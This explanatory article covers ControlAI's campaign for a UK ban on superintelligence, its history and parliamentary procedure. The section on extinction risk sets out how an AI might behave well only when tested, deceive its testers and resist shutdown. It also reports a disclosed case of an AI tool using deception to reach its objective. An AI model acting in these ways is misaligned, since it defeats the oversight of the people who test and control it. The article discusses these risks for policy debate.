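# ControlAI and the campaigns asking legislators to back a ban on superintelligence

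## What legislators are asked to support, and how a proposal becomes law in the UK

ControlAI is a UK-based non-profit that campaigns for a legal ban on the development of superintelligent AI. Its staff meet legislators, explain why some researchers believe such systems could kill everyone, and ask them to support the campaign publicly. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the House of Commons that ControlAI had written to impose such a ban. Most of the campaign's parliamentary supporters in Britain, however, have endorsed a milder proposal, binding regulation of the most powerful AI. How much the two positions differ depends partly on what each would require of AI companies and partly on how Parliament turns a proposal into law.

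### Superintelligence and the risk of extinction

Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) usually means AI more capable than humans at nearly all tasks, including science, programming, persuasion and planning. People who draft laws need a more precise definition, and the ones they use differ.

The argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction starts from how developers make AI. They train a modern system on data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, then test the result. While the system is weaker than its testers, they can hope to catch bad behaviour and switch it off. Those who fear extinction think both safeguards could fail against a system that plans and deceives better than people do. It might behave well only when tested. Whatever goal it had picked up in training, it would have a reason to gather resources and to resist shutdown,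 since it could not pursue that goal once switched off. Humans would then be competing for control with something more capable than themselves. The system could cause extinction without any malice if its goals left no room for what people need to survive.

Some of this worry comes from the developers. The LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as saying that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them", and that this needs more technical work. Sobel described superintelligence as a national security threat when he spoke for his bill. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes him calling it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

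Other researchers regard all this as speculative or remote. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long dismissed the extinction scenario and doubts that today's language models lead to human-level intelligence at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy at about the pace of earlier technologies, which leaves institutions time to adapt, and that drastic measures against a speculative danger can themselves do harm. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the case rests on reasoning and on extrapolation from weaker systems. Pinsent Masons mention recent disclosures by AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, the government body that tests advanced models), including a case in which an AI tool used deception to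 reach its objective. That example supports one step of the argument but does not settle the others. Much of the disagreement is about whether methods of control will keep pace with capability, and whether a failure would come with enough warning to correct it.

### The Statement on AI Risk

ControlAI's case to legislators relies heavily on the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

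The statement's force came from its signatories. They included Hinton and Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three of the companies building the most advanced systems. Other signatories include Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane, and Chinese scientists such as Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

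The Center for AI Safety said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared the concern. (Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.) A one-sentence statement suited that purpose because each added clause would have put off some signatories. But its brevity also limits what anyone can conclude from it. It gives no probability, date or policy, and people can sign it and continue building more powerful AI, as Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did.

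The 2023 sentence is also easy to overinterpret. The LabourList article says the experts warned of a risk "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war, but they signed a comparison of priorities, and one can think a danger deserves as much attention as nuclear war without thinking it equally likely. The UK campaign statement, which ControlAI asks British parliamentarians to sign, relies on the 2023 sentence as proof that serious people worry about extinction. The sentence is good evidence for that, but not that most AI researchers expect extinction or that the signatories want a ban.

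### Four different requests

The mildest thing a campaigner can ask of a legislator is to acknowledge publicly that AI might cause human extinction. This doesn't commit the legislator to any policy, though it may make later inaction harder to explain.

Binding regulation of the most powerful AI goes further by putting legal duties on the few companies developing it, for example to test models before release or to share the results with the government. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in 2024, had proposed requiring companies to share test results while Labour was in opposition, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. A company that met its duties could still build ever more capable systems, including superintelligence, unless the rules specifically banned that.

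Emergency shutdown powers would let ministers order a data centre or an AI system switched off in a crisis. The British version is amendment NC12, also called the "kill switch" amendment. These powers deal with systems that already exist, so they are useful only if ministers notice the emergency in time and the system can still be stopped. Those are among the assumptions that people who fear extinction are least willing to make.

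Prohibition means making it illegal to develop superintelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' summary, Sobel's bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, monitor and restrict steps towards superintelligence, and require the government to seek an international agreement aimed at a global ban.

People who want a ban will generally want regulation as well, because someone has to check that companies obey the ban. But a parliamentarian may want mandatory testing and still think a ban premature, unenforceable or bad for the economy. The LabourList article shows how easily the two positions can be conflated. It calls for a law "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal" and a few lines later, to show that the writer is not alone, cites more than 100 parliamentarians who support the ControlAI statement. Those parliamentarians had endorsed binding regulation,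 and their signatures don't show whether any of them also favour a ban.

### From a question to an Act of Parliament

Parliament has two chambers, the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords, whose members are called peers. A bill normally has to pass both before it receives royal assent and becomes an Act. Ministers control most of the timetable. Backbenchers are MPs who hold no government post and are not opposition spokespeople. They can press a cause in several ways, but most of these cannot change the law.

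The written question is the easiest tool to use. An MP or peer asks a minister for information or a statement of policy, and the reply goes on the public record. For example, Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2026) reproduces a question of 9 December 2025 about how many backbench bills had become law that session, which Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the Lords, answered on 6 January. A minister has to answer an oral question in person in the chamber, usually with a follow-up. Both kinds of question can get a minister to make a commitment or show that the government hasn't made one.

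An early day motion is a short text that MPs sign to show support. It is formally a motion for debate, but Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which researches Parliament, told the Modernisation Committee that there is "almost no chance" of a debate, let alone a vote (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

Backbench debates and debates in the Lords take more effort to secure, but they let several members build a case over an hour or more, and a minister has to respond. Even if the House approves a motion, the government normally has no legal obligation to act on it.

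Any MP or peer may propose an amendment to a government bill, provided it falls within the bill's scope. If both Houses accept it, it becomes law with the rest of the bill. The Commons will normally reject amendments that ministers oppose, since the government usually has a majority there. Peers defeat the government more often, but the Commons can then overturn their changes. Many sponsors table an amendment only to make a minister explain the government's position, and withdraw it once they have the answer.

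An MP or peer who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill on any subject, in their own wording. Its chance of becoming law depends heavily on how it enters Parliament. At the start of each session (roughly a parliamentary year), 20 MPs win places in a lottery, and their "ballot bills" get priority for the time available. Any other MP can present a bill without a speech or debate, or apply to make a speech introducing one under the ten-minute rule, as Sobel did. Peers have a separate ballot. The figures below are totals for the sessions from 2010–12 to 2023–24, taken from the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)*, which draws on the House of Commons Library and Parliament's bills database.

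| Type of private member's bill | Introduced | Became law | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot bills | 220 | 83 | 38% |
| Presentation bills | 971 | 17 | 1.8% |
| Bills starting in the Lords | 523 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Ten-minute rule bills | 806 | 5 | 0.6% |

All five ten-minute rule bills that became law date from 2014 to 2019. In the next four sessions, MPs introduced 254 more, and none became law. A February 2026 copy of UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)* lists 1,057 ten-minute rule bills, including an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) Bill that did not become law.

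Many MPs who introduce a bill under the ten-minute rule are not trying to legislate. UK Parliament's *Private Members' bills* describes the procedure as often a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed". The slot attracts them because it comes just after question time on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, when the chamber is busy and the press is watching. One MP may speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new bill, and one opponent may reply for as long. If nobody objects, the House lets the bill in without a vote, so we can learn very little from an unopposed introduction about how many MPs support the bill. The sponsor then hands the clerk a dummy bill and names a day for second reading, the debate on the bill's general principle. According to the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019), the full text need not exist until then.

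Nearly all of these bills stop at second reading. The Commons sets aside 13 Fridays a session for private members' bills, about 65 hours in all, and ballot bills have priority on the first seven. Only the first bill on the day's list is sure of a debate. Speeches have no time limit, so one or two opponents can talk until business ends at 2.30pm and push the bill to a later Friday. Supporters can force a decision only if 100 MPs vote to close the debate, and most MPs are in their constituencies on Fridays. Bills further down the list can still pass without debate at 2.30pm, but a single shout of objection blocks them. The Hansard Society notes that the objection often comes from the government.

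Ministers can also stop a bill that involves new public spending by withholding a "money resolution". The bill needs one before a committee can go through its spending provisions, and as the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* explains, only the government can propose it. A superintelligence ban with inspectors and a regulator would almost certainly need one. People who email their MP about a bill may know none of this. Lucy Powell, who chaired the Modernisation Committee as Leader of the Commons, complained of "loads of campaigning emails" about bills whose second reading was listed for the middle of a recess.

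Parliament has occasionally made major changes through private members' bills, as in 1967, when it legalised abortion and decriminalised homosexuality in England and Wales. More recent successes are mostly narrow. In an answer in January 2026, Baroness Smith listed four private members' bills from the Commons that had become law that session, two of them about dogs. A bill is more likely to have an indirect effect, by prompting the government to legislate. In 2018 Christopher Chope, a Conservative MP, blocked a bill against "upskirting" (photographing under someone's clothes without consent) with a single objection, and the government then introduced its own.

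A government bill has by far the best chance of becoming law. Ministers decide when Parliament debates it, they normally have the votes to pass it in the Commons, and by convention the Lords does not reject a bill at second reading if it carries out a manifesto promise. Campaigners for AI regulation therefore attach great importance to one line in Labour's last manifesto.

### Labour's promise of binding regulation

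Labour won the July 2024 general election in a landslide. Its manifesto chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The chapter also promised to support the AI sector and remove planning barriers to new data centres, and Labour evidently saw no conflict between these promises. It did not mention superintelligence or extinction, or propose to ban any line of research. A minister could fully keep the promise of binding regulation with a law on testing and disclosure.

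The new government referred to the idea almost at once, in the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans. The speech included a line about placing requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. But ministers did not announce an AI bill, as Leonard reported at the time in *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'*, and Bird & Bird found nothing in the accompanying briefing notes about what one might contain. In late 2025 there was still no bill, which the LabourList author, writing as a supporter of the government, blamed on "competing priorities".

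Keir Starmer, who had made the promise as Labour leader, resigned the leadership on 22 June 2026 after heavy losses in local elections, and Andy Burnham, until recently mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced him as prime minister on 20 July. There was no general election, so Burnham inherited Labour's majority and the manifesto on which the party had won it. WXXI News' *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026) put the next election about three years away. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urged the new leadership to deliver the promise. Ritchie conceded that the case for it in 2024 had relied on hypothetical future capabilities, but argued that by 2026 AI systems were powerful enough to justify it.

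## ControlAI's founding and its turn to a superintelligence ban, 2023 to 2024

ControlAI began in October 2023 as a campaign focused on the AI Safety Summit, which the British government was about to host at Bletchley Park. It then campaigned on European regulation and deepfakes, and in October 2024 it published a plan to prohibit superintelligence. The people behind it had wanted something close to a ban from the start, so the change was mostly in what they asked politicians to do.

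### Founders, structure and backers

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and runs it as chief executive. The campaign grew out of Conjecture, an AI company where he also worked in 2023. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in March 2022. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, an open-source community they had co-founded in 2020, where they helped build some of the largest freely available language models of the time.

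In mid-October 2023 ControlAI's website named nobody, so outsiders could not yet see its connection to Conjecture. The site later listed Miotti as director and mentioned his job at Conjecture. The Guardian's *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* (2023) identified Leahy as one of the people responsible for the campaign. Alfour says he originated the Direct Institutional Plan, which has been ControlAI's strategy for informing politicians since March 2025.

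ControlAI has a legal presence in the UK and the US and is a non-profit in both, according to its *About Us* page. In the UK it is a private company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), a tax status that allows far more lobbying than that of an ordinary charity. Two people listed ControlAI as their affiliation on a paper it published in October 2023. An undated staff list on its website has nine people, including policy advisers for the UK and the US, but not Leahy or Alfour.

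ControlAI's known backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Its entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register (2026) also lists an unrestricted gift of between €110,001 and €120,000 from Secure Future Research in 2025. That gift makes up nearly all the donations in the entry, and the entry gives a Washington address, so the figures probably cover only the American body, not ControlAI's total budget.

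### The Bletchley Park summit, autumn 2023

The summit's agenda included "responsible capability scaling", the idea that companies should follow guidelines when developing their most advanced systems. Anthropic and others were already writing their own, known as responsible scaling policies. Typically, a company promises to test its models as they grow more capable and to hold back if its safeguards are too weak for the capabilities the tests find.

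ControlAI wanted the governments at Bletchley not to endorse the policies. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* argues that they only looked cautious and left companies free to build ever more powerful models. Leahy told The Guardian that the policies would let politicians claim to have done something when "the actual policy is nothing". He wanted a complete moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs tasks at or above human level.

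ControlAI made its own proposals in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which rejected voluntary commitments as insufficient and called for both an international consortium to oversee advanced AI and a global cap on the computing power used to train it. ControlAI also commissioned a YouGov poll in the UK. According to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), a newsletter from another campaign group, 60% of respondents backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Few respondents can have thought much about the subject before, so the poll shows a first reaction more than a settled opinion. But it does show that ControlAI was considering a ban a year before it published a plan for one.

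ControlAI says that during these weeks it made AI a front-page topic in the UK and kept any endorsement of scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué. It also lists among its results that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, declined to use the term when asked, and that he recognised AI as a major extinction risk in a speech.

However, Sunak had his own reasons for warning about AI. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported on 19 October that he wanted the summit to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He had also planned the summit before ControlAI existed. In his speech he quoted the *Statement on AI Risk*, but said people need not lose sleep over extinction yet. ControlAI's claim about the communiqué is more specific and harder to dismiss, though nobody has shown that the campaign caused the omission.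 Any victory was also brief, because at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks of much the same kind.

The campaign annoyed some people who shared ControlAI's fears. ControlAI hired a truck to circle Parliament Square showing a video in which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%. A colleague took this as an attack on Christiano and criticised ControlAI for campaigning anonymously. Others replied that the video quoted him fairly, and that people sometimes have good reasons to speak anonymously.

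Complaints about accuracy were harder to answer. On X, ControlAI said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of AI causing human extinction at one in four. Amodei had given a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation, which is broader than extinction, and ControlAI had used the top of his range. ControlAI still makes a similar mistake in its description of the campaign, where it says that all the major AI labs admit to a 10–25% chance of AGI wiping out humanity.

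A second complaint concerned Anthropic's scaling policy. ControlAI said that such policies let companies drop their safety commitments if a rival might overtake them. Anthropic's text at the time was much narrower. It envisaged loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with government. ControlAI's summary therefore seems misleading, even if the policy was too weak.

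Leahy and Alfour had also published an essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, which accused many people in AI safety of hiding how dangerous they thought AI was and cited scaling policies as the latest example. Christiano called it "quite misleading and unnecessarily adversarial". He agreed that the world would be safer if companies built advanced AI later and more slowly, and disagreed with the campaign largely about what governments could be asked to do in 2023. He thought a coordinated slowdown would be costly and politically difficult, and expected governments to need clearer evidence of danger before agreeing to one.

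### Foundation models in the EU AI Act, November to December 2023

ControlAI next turned to Brussels, where the EU was finishing its AI Act. The negotiations covered foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build their products. In November, Euractiv (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" for these models, with codes of conduct and no system of sanctions.

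ControlAI called this an exemption and asked the EU's negotiators to reject it. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* gives two reasons. Developers cannot predict what foundation models will be able to do, so the exemption would have left the most dangerous systems unregulated. It would also have shifted legal liability for harm caused by these models to small firms that had not made them. Even a politician who thought superintelligence was science fiction could accept the second argument, because it does not involve extinction.

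The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after almost 40 hours of talks. DataEthics' *How the EU Became World Champion in Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* confirms that the three governments did not get the voluntary rules they wanted. The Act put special obligations on foundation models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

ControlAI lists the defeat of the exemption as its own achievement, but other groups also opposed it. The Future of Life Institute, a larger and older American non-profit, made a similar case in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023). We can't tell how much ControlAI contributed to the defeat. The rules that replaced the exemption were also weaker than its opponents had hoped. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which monitors lobbying, concluded that the French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had used their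 access to their governments to weaken the requirements on developers.

### Deepfakes, December 2023 to June 2024

The third campaign lasted longer and was the first in which ControlAI signed up many British legislators. ControlAI defined deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images or videos of people, made without their consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real. The definition excluded satire and memes.

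ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) asked governments to make creating and spreading deepfakes a crime and to let victims sue. It also proposed making companies further up the supply chain liable. Developers would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to stop their models producing sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, that users could not easily bypass those steps, and that their training data contained no illegal material. Companies that gave the public access to the models would have to detect and disrupt attempts to misuse them. The paper argued that police cannot solve the problem by pursuing users alone, because a few companies supply the models and billions of people can use them.

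ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* set out three ways MPs and peers could help. They could let ControlAI publicly list them as supporters, with their names and photographs, table an amendment it had already drafted, or introduce a private member's bill it had written with parliamentary lawyers. ControlAI told them the amendment would be faster than the bill.

ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 legislators from Westminster and the devolved parliaments endorsed the policy. They ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Danny Kruger, then a Conservative MP. The campaign also won a motion in the Scottish Parliament that supported ControlAI by name, and it built a coalition mostly of organisations outside the AI risk field. Insurance Journal's *‘AI Godfather’, Others Urge More Deepfake Regulation in Open Letter* (2024) described an open letter, signed by Yoshua Bengio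 among others, with the same title as ControlAI's policy brief and similar demands.

ControlAI's draft bill did not become law. In 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create sexual deepfakes of adults without consent, after a campaign led by Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, one of ControlAI's supporters. That law met part of the first demand, but it was much narrower than liability for the whole supply chain, and Baroness Owen's campaign is a more obvious cause of it than ControlAI's.

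The campaign's more lasting result may have been its contacts. Nobody in Parliament had heard of ControlAI in 2023, but a year later it knew people there whom it could approach. Alex Sobel, who introduced the superintelligence bill in 2026, had supported the deepfakes campaign, as had Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. ControlAI now lists both peers as backers of its work on superintelligence.

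In 2026 a critic within the AI safety community called the deepfakes campaign misleading, saying it exaggerated the problem with cherry-picked statistics. He also suspected that ControlAI cared about deepfakes mainly as a way to slow AI down. Alfour replied that deepfakes enable fraud and sexual abuse, that most people find the latter abhorrent, and that the critic had looked at the campaign's home page but ignored the report containing its arguments. The criticism of the statistics has some merit. The policy brief said that deepfake fraud had risen by 3,000% in a year without giving the number of cases, and a percentage increase can look enormous when the starting number is small. The critic's claim about motive was a guess, and one can sincerely oppose deepfakes while also welcoming a law that makes AI developers liable for what their models do.

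### *A Narrow Path*, October 2024

On 7 October 2024 Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) announced *A Narrow Path*, a plan for dealing with the risk of extinction from AI. (The last two names are usernames.) They assumed that the risk was real and asked what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, without one country imposing its will on the rest.

Their answer has three phases. In the first, Safety, countries pass laws and create regulators to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, Stability, international institutions keep those restrictions from collapsing when states compete or someone cheats. In the third, Flourishing, the time gained goes toward developing a science of measuring intelligence and methods for building AI that is safe by design. Miotti hoped people could then have very powerful AI under human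 control, so the plan does not reject advanced AI permanently.

The first phase rests on four conditions:

- No AI may play a major part in improving other AI systems.
- No AI may be capable of breaking out of the environment in which its operators run it.
- Developers may not build "unbounded" AI, roughly a system whose capabilities nobody can limit or predict in advance.
- Regulators must restrict the general intelligence of AI systems so that none reaches superhuman level across general tasks.

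National regulators would enforce the conditions through licensing. They would also let companies deploy a system only after seeing a valid safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.

*A Narrow Path* keeps safety testing for ordinary AI but favours prohibiting superintelligence. It argues that we do not yet have a method for controlling something more intelligent than ourselves, and cannot predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before it exists. A company can test a system only after building it, and by then, on this view, the dangerous step may already have happened. The paper therefore proposes that the law intervene earlier, by targeting the abilities and research methods that lead towards superintelligence. Sobel's 2026 bill does something similar with what it calls precursors.

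Whether this is persuasive depends on how much warning one expects. Supporters of scaling policies thought, roughly, that testers could measure each step and developers could continue until the results looked bad. The plan assumes that capabilities can increase suddenly or that models can hide them, which would make waiting for a bad result much riskier.

Some readers accepted the plan's aim but objected to its details. One early reviewer singled out the ban on AI improving AI. The plan would let a coding assistant correct typos or write trivial functions, but not play a "major role" in AI research. Programmers already asked such assistants for whole functions and then edited them, so the reviewer doubted that anyone could define a "major role" without making the rule unworkable or ineffective. He also expected companies to fight the rule hard because it would interfere with their everyday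 research. He preferred a less burdensome version that kept the other three conditions.

Participants in a later "red-teaming" exercise looked for weaknesses in ControlAI's plan. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) reviewed the plan's six policies and found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on capabilities and too few incentives for states to sign a treaty. Another reviewer pointed out that the plan relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", which is difficult to imagine in China. This is a serious problem because the plan needs China's participation.

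### Why ControlAI changed its request

Before publishing its plan, *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI had asked politicians to withhold an endorsement, keep a clause in a European law and ban deepfakes. These issues were already on the political agenda, and politicians could agree to any of the requests without having a view on extinction. London Futurists' *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti* shows the organisation in transition in late 2024, when its website still promised to control deepfakes, scaling and foundation models as well as AI itself. Superintelligence became ControlAI's main subject after the plan came out.

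Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, gives the fullest insider explanation. He writes that ControlAI started with short campaigns, partly to get its funding going, and that these covered extinction and many other topics. Experts had warned that the group's real concerns were too far from what politicians would accept. Alfour came to think the experts had misjudged the obstacle, because most policymakers had never heard the case against superintelligence.

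His account fits the timing, but he wrote it more than a year after the change, in an essay defending a strategy he had devised. The early campaigns may also have helped more than he acknowledges. They gave ControlAI a record in Parliament and some practice at drafting laws before it raised the much stranger subject of superintelligence.

ControlAI says it began briefing lawmakers in November 2024, the month after it published the plan. The campaign statement it later offered British parliamentarians left out the 20-year prohibition.

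## Why the campaign began with public acknowledgment of the risk

ControlAI first asked British legislators to acknowledge the risk by signing its campaign statement, and left the request for a ban until later. Its staff thought few legislators had heard the case for worrying about extinction, and that those who had would do little until they saw colleagues taking it seriously.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

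The Direct Institutional Plan has two steps. The first is to design policies that target superintelligence and the technologies leading to it. The second is to inform "every relevant person in the democratic process" and convince each of them to take a position on those policies. According to ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, these people include ministers, civil servants, journalists and campaign groups as well as legislators, and anyone can carry out the plan without ControlAI's involvement.

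For the first step, ControlAI turned *A Narrow Path* into shorter briefs for individual countries that propose much the same bans and licensing rules. The second step is mostly meetings, which end with a request for public support. ControlAI hopes that legislators who understand the problem will then pass national laws, and that countries with such laws will press the rest to agree to a treaty, since national laws can't stop development abroad.

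ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* explains what the organisation thought was wrong with other people's plans. It argues that groups such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could do their work perfectly and still prevent nothing, because companies can ignore the results. ControlAI also criticises people who discuss extinction among insiders but play it down in public, and donors who try to place trusted people inside AI companies and governments. One could make a version of the first complaint about ControlAI, since it relies on governments to negotiate and enforce whatever it persuades legislators to want, although it does say what it wants governments to do.

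Miotti, Amadori and Alfour give the fullest account of the reasoning in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. They start with the goal of a treaty and work backwards to what would bring one about. Only the executive branch of a government can negotiate a treaty, and in their view it seldom takes a bold position unprompted. It responds to the legislature, voters and the press, and to what officials hear from colleagues and family. A ban would also require a country to slow the improvement of general-purpose AI, give up economic and military advantages, and use money or diplomatic influence to bring in reluctant states. Miotti and his colleagues think a government would accept this only if pressure came from many directions at once.

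Miotti and colleagues add that people must worry about extinction from superintelligence in particular, because those who only vaguely dislike AI will settle for a half-measure. They therefore count it as a failure if ControlAI's staff spend time promoting concern about job losses or autonomous weapons.

This is hard to reconcile with the campaign statement, since by that standard binding regulation short of a ban is a half-measure. ControlAI answers that the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that its staff could argue for a ban once legislators understood the subject. That sequence makes sense only if a good number of signatories go on to support a ban.

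The campaign's leaders, Miotti and colleagues, put the chance of an international ban at roughly 10% with a budget of $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million. They say they produced these figures "mostly by gut feeling".

### Private worry and public silence

ControlAI asks legislators for a public signature, rather than only briefing them, because it is trying to solve two problems, ignorance of the risk and silence about it.

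Ignorance of the risk is the obstacle ControlAI's leaders talk about most. In Alfour's view, think tanks overlook it because they treat persuasion as the main difficulty and so worry about looking respectable. Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, writes that awareness "barely exists" and that a ban needs a group of countries that take superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war. Others who do similar work agree that awareness comes first. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, whose author runs a think tank and declares an interest, also puts agreement on the problem first, but argues that policymakers are worried about the wrong AI risks.

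A private briefing may convince an MP of the danger, but she may still say nothing, because the first person to talk about human extinction in a party meeting risks looking foolish. She risks much less if 30 colleagues from several parties have already signed a statement. Miotti describes the aim as common knowledge, and expects each signature to make the next one easier to get within the same country, with a weaker effect abroad. ControlAI's staff in Canada, Germany and the US could open their first meetings by saying that dozens of British lawmakers had signed.

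Research on legislatures gives this some support. Legislators vote on far more subjects than they can study. Donald Matthews and James Stimson argued in *Yeas and Nays* (1975) that members of the US House of Representatives cope by taking cues from trusted colleagues who know the subject. A signature could work as such a cue. If so, it matters who signs as well as how many. A former defence secretary such as Lord Browne may influence colleagues on a security question more than several MPs with no background in it.

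In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model to explain why some crowds riot and similar ones do not. It can also help explain when signatures would spread by themselves. Suppose ten legislators all privately worry about superintelligence, and each will say so publicly once a certain number of the others have, a number called the legislator's threshold. A legislator with a threshold of 0 will speak first, and one with a threshold of 4 will wait for four others.

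| Group | Thresholds of the ten legislators | How many end up speaking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| C | 0, 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 4 |

In group A, the first speaker prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and so on until all ten have spoken. Group B differs by one person, who wants two colleagues to go first instead of one. Its ten legislators are almost as willing to speak as those in group A, but no one follows the first speaker. A campaign only has to persuade any one of the nine silent legislators, for instance through a briefing, to speak without waiting. Two people will then have spoken, and the others will follow in turn.

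Group C is harder. Four legislators speak, but each of the other six will speak only after seven others have. The campaign has to win over three of them individually before the last three will join without further effort. After four signatures, groups A and C look the same from outside, so a campaigner can infer very little from early momentum about whether the process will continue.

We can't observe real thresholds, but the theory predicts that briefings will succeed more often as signatures accumulate, and ControlAI's figures fit that prediction. About one in three of the parliamentarians it briefed had signed by May 2025. A year later the cumulative rate was close to one in two, so the rate for the later meetings must have been higher still. Other explanations fit the figures equally well. Miotti says the briefing improves every week, AI was in the news more in 2026 than in 2024, and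 the parliamentarians who accept a meeting may have changed. To separate these explanations, someone would have to vary what legislators hear about their colleagues' signatures and compare the results, and nobody appears to have tried.

The example also assumes that the legislators share the same worry, but those who break their silence about AI won't necessarily talk about extinction. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that members of a US congressional subcommittee each shared anxieties at a roundtable on AI in April 2026. They do seem to have spoken more freely as a group, but one worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about pornographic images of real people, and a third about AI refusing on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force.

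Common knowledge also does not guarantee action. *Coordination by common knowledge to prevent uncontrollable AI*, an essay sympathetic to the idea, notes that people everywhere know about climate change, and know that others know, while many governments and companies carry on much as before. It also gives more encouraging cases, such as the bans on biological weapons and slavery, where a shared view that something was wrong came before the law. ControlAI needs superintelligence to resemble these cases more than climate change, but giving up superintelligence would be expensive, as acting on climate change is.

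### What happened in the briefings

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians and had given more than 140 briefings by early 2026. When ControlAI showed its draft statement to some MPs and staffers, they said nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez found this discouraging and at times believed they were right.

ControlAI kept the word. García Martínez thought one should weigh criticism by how many people have offered it and how much the point matters. She would drop a minor detail after a few complaints, but wanted far more evidence before giving up the central message. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, so the prediction was wrong. But at least half of those briefed did not sign, and ControlAI never tested a version without the word, so we don't know how many more might have signed without it.

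The statement's wording makes the word "extinction" easier for MPs to accept. It begins with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The signatories themselves say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should introduce the binding regulation it has promised. An MP who doubts that AI will kill anyone can therefore still sign the statement.

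García Martínez uses the same method in conversation. She explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a policy adviser who announces that AI could cause extinction has to prove it on the spot, without much authority. So she instead shows the parliamentarian the *Statement on AI Risk* and its signatories, then asks what could have worried these people. If the parliamentarian suspects company heads of hyping their products, she points to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who risked millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This is a fair reply to the charge of self-interest, but it can't show that the scientists are right.

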